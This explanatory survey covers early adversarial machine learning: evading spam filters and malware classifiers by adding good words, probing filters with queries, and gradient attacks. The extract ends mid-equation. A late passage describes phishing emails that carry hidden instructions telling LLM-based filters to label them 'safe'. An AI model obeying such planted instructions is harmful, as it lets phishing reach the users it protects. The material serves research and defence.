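# Adversarial machine learning before 2014: evasion attacks in spam and security research

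## How does a learned spam filter work, and how was the spammer first modelled?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. Early work mostly concerned classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. In the usual theory, the inputs a classifier receives in use come from the same source as its training examples. Spammers, fraudsters and malware writers deliberately break this assumption because they profit when a classifier mislabels what they send. Researchers in data mining and computer security began to study this problem mathematically in 2004, nearly a decade before similar failures in deep neural networks (the many-layered models behind modern image recognition) drew wide attention.

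In an *evasion attack*, the attacker changes an input so that an already trained classifier mislabels it, as when a spammer pads an advertisement with the vocabulary of office mail. In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong rule. For example, a spammer might flood a mail provider with junk full of the words "agenda" and "meeting", hoping that the next filter will block real office mail. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also distinguishes attacks during training from attacks during deployment. The term *adversarial example* dates from the work on deep networks in 2013–14 and came to mean any input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it.

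### Scoring a message

The standard learned spam filter of the early 2000s was naive Bayes, which Sahami, Dumais and colleagues applied to spam in their 1998 paper *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. From hand-labelled mail, the filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages. Given a new message, it multiplies the probabilities of the words as if each were independent evidence. The method is called "naive" because words do not occur independently.

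Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the result as

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

A naive Bayes filter gives each word a fixed weight, its *log-odds*. With natural logarithms, a word twenty times more common in spam than in legitimate mail has a weight of about +3, and a word seven times more common in legitimate mail has a weight of about −2. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold, which makes it a *linear classifier*. Words that are more common in legitimate mail are called *good words* because their negative weights lower the spam score. The widely used filters Bogofilter, SpamAssassin and SpamBayes relied on naive Bayes scoring.

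The best threshold depends on how bad each of the two possible errors is. A *false negative* is a spam message that gets through, and a *false positive* is a legitimate message that the filter blocks. Most people would rather delete some spam than miss a legitimate message, so Sahami and colleagues had their filter block a message only if its estimated probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%. Their best version also used phrases and clues such as the sender's domain. On 251 test messages, it caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate messages.

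Suppose a filter has a threshold of 0 and gives words the weights *free* +2, *pills* +3, *tablets* +0.5, *agenda* −2, *meeting* −1.5, *regards* −1 and *minutes* −0.8. The message "Free pills" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. A spammer who can only add words needs four of them to get below the threshold. Adding *agenda* lowers the score to 3, *meeting* to 1.5, *regards* to 0.5 and *minutes* to −0.3. A spammer who can also replace words needs only three changes. Replacing *pills* with *tablets* removes 2.5 points while still offering the recipient free medicine, and adding *agenda* and *meeting* then lowers the score to −1.

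### The spammer as a player

Spammers were already altering their messages by hand to get past filters, and filter makers were updating the filters by hand. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) set out to automate the filter makers' response. They noted that methods for "concept drift", meaning data whose character changes over time, do not solve the problem because they do not let the change depend on the classifier, and spam changes because of the filter. They therefore described the situation as a game between two players, each with its own gains and costs.

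The defender gains from each correct label and loses from each wrong one, with a different loss for each kind of error. Measuring a feature of the input may also have a cost, but in spam filtering that cost is close to zero, so the experiments did not test this part of the model. The spammer gains when a spam gets through, but each change to the message has a cost, and the spammer's total cost is the sum of these. Legitimate messages stay unchanged. The spammer finds the lowest-cost disguise that gets past the filter and uses it if it costs less than the resulting gain. Otherwise, the spammer sends the message unaltered. This condition matters because a spam edited so heavily that it no longer sells anything is worthless to the spammer.

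A game theorist would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists when each change either costs one unit or is impossible. But they considered finding one hopeless in general, because the number of strategies to compare grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. They also doubted that real opponents play optimally, which is a condition for using equilibrium strategies. Instead, they modelled the two sides as taking turns. The filter learns from untouched mail, the spammer works out the best attack on that filter, and the filter's operator works out the best reply. Most of their analysis covers this single round.

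#### The cheapest disguise

The spammer's move is an optimisation problem. Let *gap* be the distance by which a message's score exceeds the threshold, which is 5 for "Free pills". For each possible change, let δ be 1 if the spammer makes it and 0 if not. The spammer then wants to

minimise Σ (price of change) × δ

subject to Σ (points the change takes off the score) × δ ≥ gap,

with at most one new value for each feature. This is an integer linear program: the objective and the constraints are sums, and the unknowns are whole numbers.

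If the spammer can only add words and every addition carries the same penalty for the spammer, the best method is to add the most effective good word, then the next, until the message crosses the threshold. This method can fail when the penalties differ. Suppose that a message scores 1.8 points above the threshold, that adding *agenda* lowers the score by 2 points for a penalty of 3, and that adding *meeting* lowers it by 1.5 points for a penalty of 2. *Meeting* removes more points per unit of penalty, but it is not enough alone. A spammer who starts with it ends up adding both words for a total penalty of 5, when *agenda* alone would have been enough for a penalty of 3. The same difficulty arises in the knapsack problem, where one must choose items of different values and weights to fill a bag of limited capacity. Dalvi and colleagues use the knapsack problem to show that finding the disguise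 with the lowest total penalty is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

Dynamic programming can still find an approximate solution quickly. The method first rounds the scores to whole steps, say tenths of a point, so that a gap of 5 becomes 50 steps. It then builds a table in which entry (*i*, *w*) holds the lowest price for reducing the score by *w* steps using only the first *i* features. To fill an entry, it considers each permitted value of feature *i*, including the present one, and adds the price of that change to the price of covering the remaining steps with the first *i* − 1 features. The entry is the smallest total. The work grows in proportion to the gap in steps times the total number of feature values. Finer rounding can bring the answer as close to the true optimum as desired, but it makes the table larger. A simple test also rules out hopeless cases.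 If even the best-value change lowers the score by fewer points per unit of price than the gap divided by the spammer's gain, any disguise that closes the gap will have a price higher than that gain.

#### The filter's reply

Once the spammer has moved, only one quantity in the naive Bayes calculation is out of date, namely the probability of receiving a given message from a spammer. Legitimate mail looks as it did before. The adversary-aware filter therefore replaces that one probability. For a received message *x*′, it computes

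P′(*x*′ | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam) + I(*x*′) P(*x*′ | spam)

where the sum runs over every other spam *x* whose cheapest disguise is *x*′, provided the spammer can afford it. The last term covers the possibility that a spammer wrote *x*′ just as it stands. I(*x*′) is 1 if a spammer would have left such a message alone, either because the plain filter lets it through anyway or because no disguise is worth the price, and 0 otherwise.

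Suppose the spammer can only add words, and the invented filter receives "free pills agenda meeting regards minutes". The message scores −0.3, so plain naive Bayes lets it through. But the spammer could have started with "free pills" and none, one, two or three of the four good words, then added the rest to produce exactly this message. That makes fifteen possible originals, and the adversary-aware filter adds all their probabilities to the case for spam. The same reasoning helps legitimate mail that looks like undisguised spam, which becomes less suspicious because a competent spammer would have disguised it.

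The number of possible originals roughly doubles with each extra word, which would make the sum impractical to compute for long disguises. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a partly disguised spam has the same easiest disguise as the original, as the fifteen messages above illustrate, and used this to set upper and lower bounds on the sum. The lower bound counts only the originals one change away, four of them in the example. Using the lower bound to classify messages worked well in their experiments.

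### How well the reply worked

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams that the list received. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam that got through. In the simplest scenario, each added word lost the spammer one unit, so the limit was 20 words. In another, the loss was based on characters instead, with a limit of 200. In a third, the spammer could not add anything but could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The filter gained 1 for each correct label, and lost 1 for each missed spam and 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked. At a penalty of 10, the filter therefore blocks a message only when the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1, and at 1,000 only when they exceed about 500 to 1.

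| Spams missed, out of 481 | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain naive Bayes, no attack | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Plain naive Bayes, words added | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Adversary-aware filter, words added | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Plain naive Bayes, words priced by length | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Adversary-aware filter, words priced by length | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Plain naive Bayes, synonyms swapped | 408 | 413 | 414 |
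| Adversary-aware filter, synonyms swapped | 164 | 196 | 229 |

Twenty words were enough to get every spam past the plain naive Bayes filter. Against the same attack, the adversary-aware filter did as well as the plain one had on unaltered mail. At a penalty of 10, it also cut blocked legitimate messages from two to none. On a second collection, with 789 spams and 642 legitimate messages, the attack pushed the plain filter's average utility below zero, while the adversary-aware filter still caught a large share of the spam.

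The drop from 481 misses to 93 is striking, but the simulated spammer followed exactly the procedure that the filter inverts, with the same penalty for each change, the same limit on the total penalty and the same word weights. The disguise itself therefore nearly identified a message as spam, since it contained just the good words that the filter predicted and no more than the message needed. The figure of 93 is best read as what a filter can achieve when its operator has predicted the spammer's behaviour perfectly. Synonym swaps were harder to undo even then, and Dalvi and colleagues do not explain why. They found that a filter trained on one collection did only marginally worse on the other, which is reassuring about ordinary differences in mail but is little evidence of how it would do against a spammer who follows a different procedure.

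They also ran the game for many rounds on Ling-Spam, with the spammer adding words to its messages. In each round, the spammer trains a new naive Bayes model on the latest filter's labels and computes the smallest additions that would get its spam past that model. The operator responds with an adversary-aware filter built on the same model. This filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but average utility kept alternating between two values instead of settling.

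Suppose the spammer stuffs one round's messages with *agenda* and *meeting*. The next model learns from that round's mail, in which those words are common in spam, so it no longer treats them as good words. The spammer then switches to other words. A round later, *agenda* is rare in spam again, so the newest model gives it a negative weight again and the spammer goes back to it. The cycle seems to depend on each model learning only from the latest round. A model trained on several rounds of mail would presumably give *agenda* a less favourable weight even after spammers had dropped it, but the published experiments don't include such a model.

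### What the model assumes

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the training data are clean, which rules out poisoning. In their model, each side knows all the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer also knows the trained filter down to its word weights. The spammer assumes the filter is plain naive Bayes and does not expect it to adapt, while the operator expects the spammer to use the optimal attack on plain naive Bayes. They conceded that full knowledge is unlikely in practice, but thought each side could usually make a rough guess at the other's parameters.

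The earlier model assumes that the spammer never expects the filter to adapt, even though the paper that introduced it describes the contest as never-ending. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton criticised this assumption in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* and looked for the equilibrium directly. Their spammer commits to a way of altering messages, knowing that the operator will see it and respond with the best possible classifier. They tested the model on simulated data with six numerical attributes. With equal penalties for the two kinds of error, a spammer who could alter messages without losing profit raised the expected gain from 0.19 to 0.50. When alteration reduced the profit from each message, the gain rose only to about 0.20. The paper suggests building filters on features that are expensive to fake, such as the sender's network address, which seems sound even if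 one doubts the game model. The model still assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, which Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton defend for spam on the ground that much of the data is public.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it "unrealistic" to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, since real attackers must learn about it from prior knowledge, observation and experiments such as sending test messages.

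Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial classification* that the operator of a filter does not know the spammer's payoffs and beliefs, and that most work based on the 2004 model kept its assumption of common knowledge because that assumption is customary in game theory. They use instead adversarial risk analysis, a branch of decision theory that advises one party and treats the opponent's choice as uncertain. The 2004 calculation gives a possible original message full weight if the received message *x*′ is its lowest-cost disguise, and no weight otherwise. Naveiro and colleagues weight each possible original by the probability that the spammer would turn it into *x*′.

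They estimate that probability by simulation. The operator puts a probability distribution on everything unknown about the spammer, including the payoffs, the effort a change takes, the attitude to risk, and the spammer's own estimate of the chance of being caught. The distributions are wider where the operator knows less. The program draws a set of values, works out the best attack for a spammer with those values, and repeats this 1,000 times. The estimate is the share of draws in which the spammer turns *x* into *x*′. The spammer's estimate of being caught is hard to model because it depends on what the spammer believes about the filter, which depends in turn on what the spammer thinks the operator believes about spammers, and so on indefinitely. They advise stopping at the level where the operator has no more information, and in the experiments they centre the distribution for this estimate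 on the filter's own probability that the message is spam.

The most direct test of the objection used a public set of 4,601 messages and a spammer who could add at most one word. When the spammer's beliefs were close to what the operator had assumed, a filter with a fixed forecast did about as well as one that allowed for uncertainty. As the beliefs moved further from that assumption, the filter with the fixed forecast lost accuracy, while the other stayed above 89% at every setting. The first version of this test favoured the method because it drew the spammer's beliefs from the same family of distributions that the filter assumed. With a different kind of error, the accuracy still stayed above 87%. Allowing for too much uncertainty made the filter perform worse when the spammer behaved as expected.

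This is fair evidence that a defender should not rely on a single model of the attacker, though it comes from very small attacks. With *n* words in the vocabulary, a message may have up to 2ⁿ possible originals, and each needs its own simulation. Even if the spammer can add at most *k* words, the number of originals grows like *n* to the power *k*. Examining a random half of them roughly halved the typical computing time and lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%, but the largest attack that Naveiro and colleagues report adds two words, whereas the 2004 spammer could add twenty. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for larger problems that applies to differentiable classifiers, whose output responds smoothly to small adjustments. The method simulates attacks during training, so the classifier learns from disguised messages in advance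 and does not have to reconstruct the possible originals of each message that arrives.

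## How much can a spammer learn by testing a filter?

A spammer who cannot read a filter's word weights can still guess at good words, or send test messages and see which ones arrive. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source mail filter POPFile, tried both on his own program and presented the results at MIT in 2004. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls that when he tried guessing, by padding a short spam with random words, only 0.04% of the copies got through. He then added a remote image that signalled when a copy had reached the reader, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the outcomes. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past POPFile. He thought the attack impractical, and the spammer receives no signal if the mail program does not load remote images.

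Spammers could also find good words on public web pages. The programmer Paul Graham had argued in 2002 that the best ones, such as the names of a person's friends or terms from their work, differ for every recipient and that spammers cannot know them. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied with a small experiment in a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*. He looked at the uncommon words that appeared near his own address online and found that about 40% were "pure ham" (ham is legitimate mail). This method worked less well than the one with feedback, but it needed no test messages.

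Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2004, tried guessing against two other filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They took one very short spam that both filters caught, added between 10 and 400 words, and made 1,000 versions at each length. The words came either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words with the spam-like ones removed. CRM114 caught every version, but SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse. With 50 common words added, it passed none of the versions as legitimate but labeled 984 of them "unsure". With 100 it passed 943, and with 200 it passed them all. Dictionary words were less effective, though adding 400 of them still got 858 versions through. Training SpamBayes on the original spam helped only a little, reducing the number passed with 100 common words from 943 to 735.

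A single spam is limited evidence, and Graham-Cumming also mentions the criticism that the test messages had almost no header information, which most such filters rely on heavily. Random words were useless against POPFile in one experiment but fairly effective against SpamBayes in the other. Wittel and Wu suggest that the filters' training mail or scoring methods may explain the difference.

### A near-cheapest disguise from yes-or-no answers

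These tests left open how many queries an attacker needs in general, and how close the result comes to the best possible disguise. Lowd and Meek turned both into mathematical questions in *Adversarial Learning*. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, knows which features the filter might use, and can send it any message as a query. The only answer is the label. The attacker also has an ideal spam *x*\*, the version that would sell best, and a cost for departing from it:

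cost(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ\*|

where *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. The aim is a message that passes and costs at most *k* times the minimum. The number of queries may grow only as a polynomial in the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the filter and the two starting messages. Lowd and Meek call this task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, but the attacker does not have to reconstruct the whole filter.

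Attackers can learn almost nothing about some classifiers by testing them. If a filter passes only two possible messages and the attacker has the one that suits them less, only a lucky guess or an exponentially long search will find the other. Linear classifiers are much easier to learn about through testing because each feature changes the score in the same direction and by the same amount in every message.

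The attack begins with a search for two messages that differ in one feature and get different labels. The invented filter with the threshold of 0 blocks "free pills" and passes the legitimate message "agenda meeting regards". The attacker adds or removes one word at a time to turn the first message into the second, and queries the filter after each change. Adding *agenda*, *meeting* and *regards* lowers the score from 5 to 0.5, which the filter still blocks. Removing *free* lowers it to −1.5, and the message passes. The attacker sees only the labels, but now knows that *free* counts towards spam and that the message before the last step was close to the threshold. With *n* features, this search takes at most *n* queries.

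Suppose first that features can take any numerical value. The attacker assigns a weight of 1 or −1 to the feature that differs between the two messages and measures the other weights against it. This is harmless because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no label. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval between that feature's two values to find a message that only just passes, then moves the feature one more unit in the safe direction, which puts the message about one point below the threshold. From there, the attacker changes each of the other features alone, in growing steps until the label flips, and again halves the interval repeatedly to locate the flip. A feature that has to move four units to make up the one point has a weight of a quarter. Each halving takes one query, so extra precision takes few additional queries.

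Once the attacker knows the weights, the best disguise changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. The knapsack difficulty from the 2004 model does not arise here because the attacker can change a continuous feature by exactly the amount needed. Lowd and Meek prove that this method gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost, for any small ε the attacker chooses. The proof assumes that the attacker can make the whole change in one feature at a constant cost per unit, which few real features would allow.

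A word is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot measure its weight by changing it in small steps. Even deciding whether a given word can ever change a label is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek show this with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a given set of whole numbers add up to exactly *t*. In their construction, each number is the weight of one word, the filter's threshold is *t*, and one extra word has a weight of one half. The extra word can tip a message over the threshold only if the weights of the other words in it add up to exactly *t*. The problem is therefore hard even for an attacker who knows the weights.

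The attacker can still find a disguise that needs few changes without settling that question, provided every change counts equally. The procedure starts from the legitimate message, which passes the filter but differs from the ideal spam in many words. It undoes a change if the message still passes without it, and it replaces two changes with a single new one if the result still passes. It stops when neither step works, and the final message has at most twice as many changes as the minimum needed to pass.

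To see why, suppose that the ideal spam scores *G* points too many to pass, that some message passes with only *m* changes, and that the procedure has stopped at a message with more than 2*m* changes. The *m* changes together remove at least *G* points, so the best of them removes at least *G*/*m*. Every change in the procedure's message is necessary, so if the attacker leaves one out, the others remove less than *G*. There are at least 2*m* others, so they form at least *m* pairs, and at least one pair removes less than *G*/*m*. If the attacker replaced that pair with the best of the *m* changes, the procedure's message would still pass with one fewer change, so the procedure would not have stopped. The full proof also deals with changes that the two messages share.

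Lowd and Meek tested an efficient version of this procedure on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, hand-labelled by their recipients. One filter was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which is also linear but sets all its weights together to best predict the labels. They measured the cost of the simulated attack by the number of words added or disguised. The attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words from the filter's features.

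In all six combinations, the median disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the optimum, and the worst needed 50% more, well within the guaranteed limit of twice the optimum. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000. The short word lists offered a better trade-off between queries and changes. Against naive Bayes, the full dictionary led to a median of 23 changes after 261,000 queries, while the common words led to 34 changes after only 25,000. The longest run took almost 6.5 million queries.

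These medians exclude runs in which the attacker never found the first pair of messages, which happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. The attacker could change words only in the body of the message, and sometimes other features, such as those in the header, decided the label on their own. Lowd and Meek expect that a different starting pair would usually solve the problem, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

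### Good words in bulk

A spammer with millions of messages to send wants a list of words that works for most of them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek used the same Hotmail data to estimate how many added words would get half of the spam that each filter blocked past that filter. The simpler of their two query-based attacks takes a message that the filter only just blocks and adds dictionary words one at a time. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. The more thorough attack finds the strongest good words by first adding a spam-like word to the message, so that only a good word with a larger weight can bring it below the threshold.

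| Words needed to free half the blocked spam (average queries) | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess without queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The guesses in the first row came from comparing word frequencies in ordinary English with those in a public archive of spam. They somewhat overstate the attacker's success, since each is the best result from four collections of English. The 112 words for naive Bayes came from Reuters news articles, but a spammer using that collection against maximum entropy would have needed 735. The 149 for maximum entropy came from Usenet discussion groups, and a spammer using those against naive Bayes would have needed 257. Without feedback, a spammer would not know which collection to choose.

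An attack using the most common English words needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, and adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. By 2004 most mail was spam, and many spammers were already padding their messages with random words, so the filters had learned to associate those words with spam. This may also explain part of the earlier disagreement, because how well random words work depends on how much padded spam was in a filter's training data.

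The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail. It missed 31% fewer spams when both filters were set to block 10% of legitimate messages. But nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam was exactly one point above the threshold. On that scale, the strongest good word was worth 0.63 points in the maximum entropy filter and only 0.13 in naive Bayes, though the average good word was worth about the same in both. A spammer who guessed words would therefore gain little against the maximum entropy filter, but one who could search for the strongest words would gain a great deal. The maximum entropy filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes after its weights were forced to stay smaller, which raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100%.

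Sending tens of thousands of test queries makes more sense when the filter protects many accounts. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 queries are reasonable for a campaign of 10 million messages, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A large provider that uses one filter for all its users is therefore the most attractive target.

### Retraining as a defence

Graham-Cumming says that denying the spammer feedback defeats attacks of this kind "trivially". That is true of his own attack, which relied on remote images, but less clear for a spammer who opens an account behind the same filter, as Lowd and Meek assume. Lowd and Meek also considered having the filter sometimes give a wrong answer on purpose. They rejected the idea because an attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, while ordinary users suffer the extra mistakes.

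Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. They split 10,000 later messages into two halves, padded the spam in the first half with words from a list of 1,000 good words, and added these messages to the training data with extra weight. They then tested the original and retrained filters on the second half. Before retraining, padding spam with the first good words found cut the amount that naive Bayes caught by 63%, and padding it with the strongest good words cut it by 87%. The amount that maximum entropy caught fell by over 99% with either set of words. After retraining, both filters caught almost exactly as much padded spam as they had caught unpadded spam before any attack.

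The simulated spammer, however, did not search for new words once the filter had changed. The experiment shows that retraining can neutralise a word list already in use, but not that a retrained filter can withstand a spammer who starts testing again. Lowd and Meek say they assume, "and hope!", that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

Retraining on padded spam may also make a filter treat ordinary words as signs of spam, in which case the padding is a poisoning attack, whether or not the spammer intended one. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used for both training and testing. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

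### Added and hidden text in 2025 and 2026

Adding legitimate text can help spam evade even neural filters, which take account of word order and context. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) trained six neural filters and added a legitimate sentence to each spam. They describe all six as highly resilient. Overall accuracy stayed above 91% for five of them, but that figure includes unaltered legitimate mail. The two weakest of the five missed about 16% and 18% of the altered spam, up from 5% and 1% before the sentence was added. The published numbers for the sixth filter contradict the description in the paper's text.

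Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, got a more alarming result with filters built on GPT-2 and BERT, two small, older language models. They found good words by attacking a simpler classifier, then inserted them at various points in each spam, either as a list or worked into sentences. When the words came at the very beginning, every filter missed every spam. When they came after the first sentence, the filters missed between 27% and 53% of the spam. Words added at the end had little effect. Tang and Li attribute this pattern to the effect of early context on how a model processes later text. But their filters processed only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, so words added at the start may have pushed the advertisement past that limit, and words added at the end were often never processed.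 The experiment is therefore poor evidence about filters that process whole messages.

In real mail, much of the added text is invisible to the recipient. *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) already listed "invisible ink", such as white words on a white background. *Too salty to handle*, a 2025 report by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, found widespread use of hidden irrelevant text in malicious email. It also found such text far more often in spam and other threats than in legitimate messages, so a filter that can detect the concealment gains a useful clue. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the email security company Barracuda identified more than a million phishing messages with added text meant to mislead AI-based filters. That number measures how popular the method is with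 attackers, but not how often it works.

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes phishers who used invisible characters to break up words that email filters look for. Microsoft's figures, relayed in BugsToday's *Phishers Are Hiding Inside Text You Can't See* (2026), put the campaign's peak at 2.37 million messages in a day. Other layers of protection, including sender reputation, link checks and machine learning, still caught more than 99% of the messages. Disguising the text does little for a spammer when the filter also checks where a message comes from and where its links lead.

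If a filter uses a large language model, a spammer can also add instructions addressed to the model. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda found phishing messages with hidden instructions for AI assistants. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari et al., 2025) tested three leading models of 2025 on 1,000 phishing messages that each contained an instruction to answer "safe". All three caught the large majority, and the weakest missed about one in eight. The paper gives no miss rate for the same messages without the instruction, so some or even most of those misses may have had other causes.

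## Did more complex classifiers resist evasion?

Both filters that Lowd and Meek attacked were linear. Between 2006 and 2012, other researchers studied more kinds of attack and classifier. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks by three properties. An attack is causative if it influences the training data and exploratory if it only probes or analyses the finished system. It is targeted if the attacker cares about one particular input and indiscriminate if any success will do. It violates integrity if malicious inputs get through, and availability if it causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. In these terms, evasion is an exploratory attack on integrity, and poisoning is causative. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) describes a defence in which a linear classifier is trained to make as few errors as possible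 when an opponent deletes the *K* most useful features from each input. This discourages the classifier from relying on any small group of features. On handwritten digits and on spam, it generally lost less accuracy than an ordinary linear classifier when features were missing. But the digit tests deleted pixels at random and the spam tests followed the same design, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against a deliberate attacker.

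*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) extended Lowd and Meek's query attack to classifiers that divide all possible inputs into two sets, one of which is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not in a crescent. Linear classifiers qualify, and so do anomaly detectors that accept whatever lies within a sphere around normal data. Suppose that the blocked inputs form the convex set and that the attacker wants to keep the weighted total of changes to an ideal input as small as possible. The inputs whose weighted total is at most *C* form a diamond around the ideal input, and each corner of the diamond changes only one feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, it must block the whole diamond, so no disguise has a total below *C*. If one corner passes, the attacker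 has a disguise with a total of exactly *C*. By trying larger and smaller diamonds, the attacker closes in on the minimum. With *n* features, each diamond takes at most 2*n* queries. The attacker never has to map the boundary between the two sets, which can take exponentially many queries for convex sets in general. A curved boundary therefore doesn't prevent evasion by itself, at least when features can take any numerical value. The method does not cover classifiers for which neither set is convex.

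### A classifier that seemed almost immune

Much of the evidence about such classifiers comes from malicious PDF files. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) explains that PDFs were the most dangerous kind of infected document from 2010 to 2014, and that researchers built many machine-learning detectors for malicious PDFs. PDFs are also easy to experiment with. Each is a collection of linked objects labelled with keywords such as /Page or /JavaScript, and anyone can append new objects without rebuilding the file.

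Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, built a detector that ignores what a document contains and looks only at how its objects are linked. Malicious files often have a path from the "open" action to a script, for example, and often lack metadata. One of the classifiers they trained on such paths was a *support vector machine* (SVM), which places the boundary between two classes so as to leave the widest possible gap between their training examples. A linear SVM gives each feature a fixed weight, like the spam filters. A nonlinear SVM compares the new input *x* with the training examples *x*ᵢ:

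score(*x*) = Σ αᵢ *y*ᵢ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *y*ᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is the influence that training gives to the example, and *b* is a constant. The function *k*, called the kernel, measures similarity. Šrndić and Laskov used the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

*k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = exp(−γ ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²)

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster if γ is large. The effect of adding a feature now depends on everything else in the file, so there is no fixed list of features that always lower the score.

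Šrndić and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the classifier and can add content to a malicious file but not remove any. A decision tree, which sorts files through a series of yes-or-no tests, was trivial to evade because a single added feature could send a file down a different branch. To attack the SVMs, they took the file classified as legitimate with the highest confidence and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious test examples. This cut the linear SVM's detection accuracy to about 50%. The RBF SVM missed 28 of the malicious examples before the attack and 30 after it. The paper reports a success rate of 0.025%, although two additional misses in 5,000 is 0.04%.

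They called this robustness surprising and had no rigorous explanation for it. They suspected that evasion was hard because the attacker controls only the raw features, while the classifier relies on a complicated transformation of them that is hard to reverse. They also suggested that classifiers that are easy to interpret may be easy to evade for the same reason. But the experiment tested only one crude disguise, which added a legitimate file's features to a malicious file. The malicious file keeps all its own features, so the result need not resemble any real legitimate file. An attacker who searched for the right combination of additions might do much better.

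### Following the score downhill

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, provided such a search. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors. Earlier attackers had looked for the cheapest change that gets an input past the threshold. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that a defender can stop an input that only just passes by moving the threshold slightly. Their attacker therefore fixes a limit on the changes and looks for the lowest score within it:

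minimise *g*(*x*) subject to *d*(*x*, *x*⁰) ≤ *d*max

where *g* is the classifier's score, *x*⁰ is the original malicious input and *d* is the distance between the two, such as the number of added keywords.

The method requires a score that changes smoothly with the input, so that the attacker can calculate its *gradient*. The gradient lists how fast the score rises as each feature increases, and moving in the opposite direction lowers the score fastest. The attacker takes a small step from *x*⁰ in that direction, recalculates the gradient and steps again. If a step goes beyond *d*max, the attacker moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region. The search stops when further steps barely improve the result. If features must be whole numbers, the attacker chooses the permitted change that best matches the direction of descent.

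For a linear classifier with weights *w*, the gradient is

∇*g*(*x*) = *w*

It is the same for every input, so the attacker keeps changing the most effective feature until it reaches its limit, then turns to the next. This is essentially the good word attack. For an SVM with the RBF kernel, the gradient is

∇*g*(*x*) = −2γ Σ αᵢ *y*ᵢ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) (*x* − *x*ᵢ)

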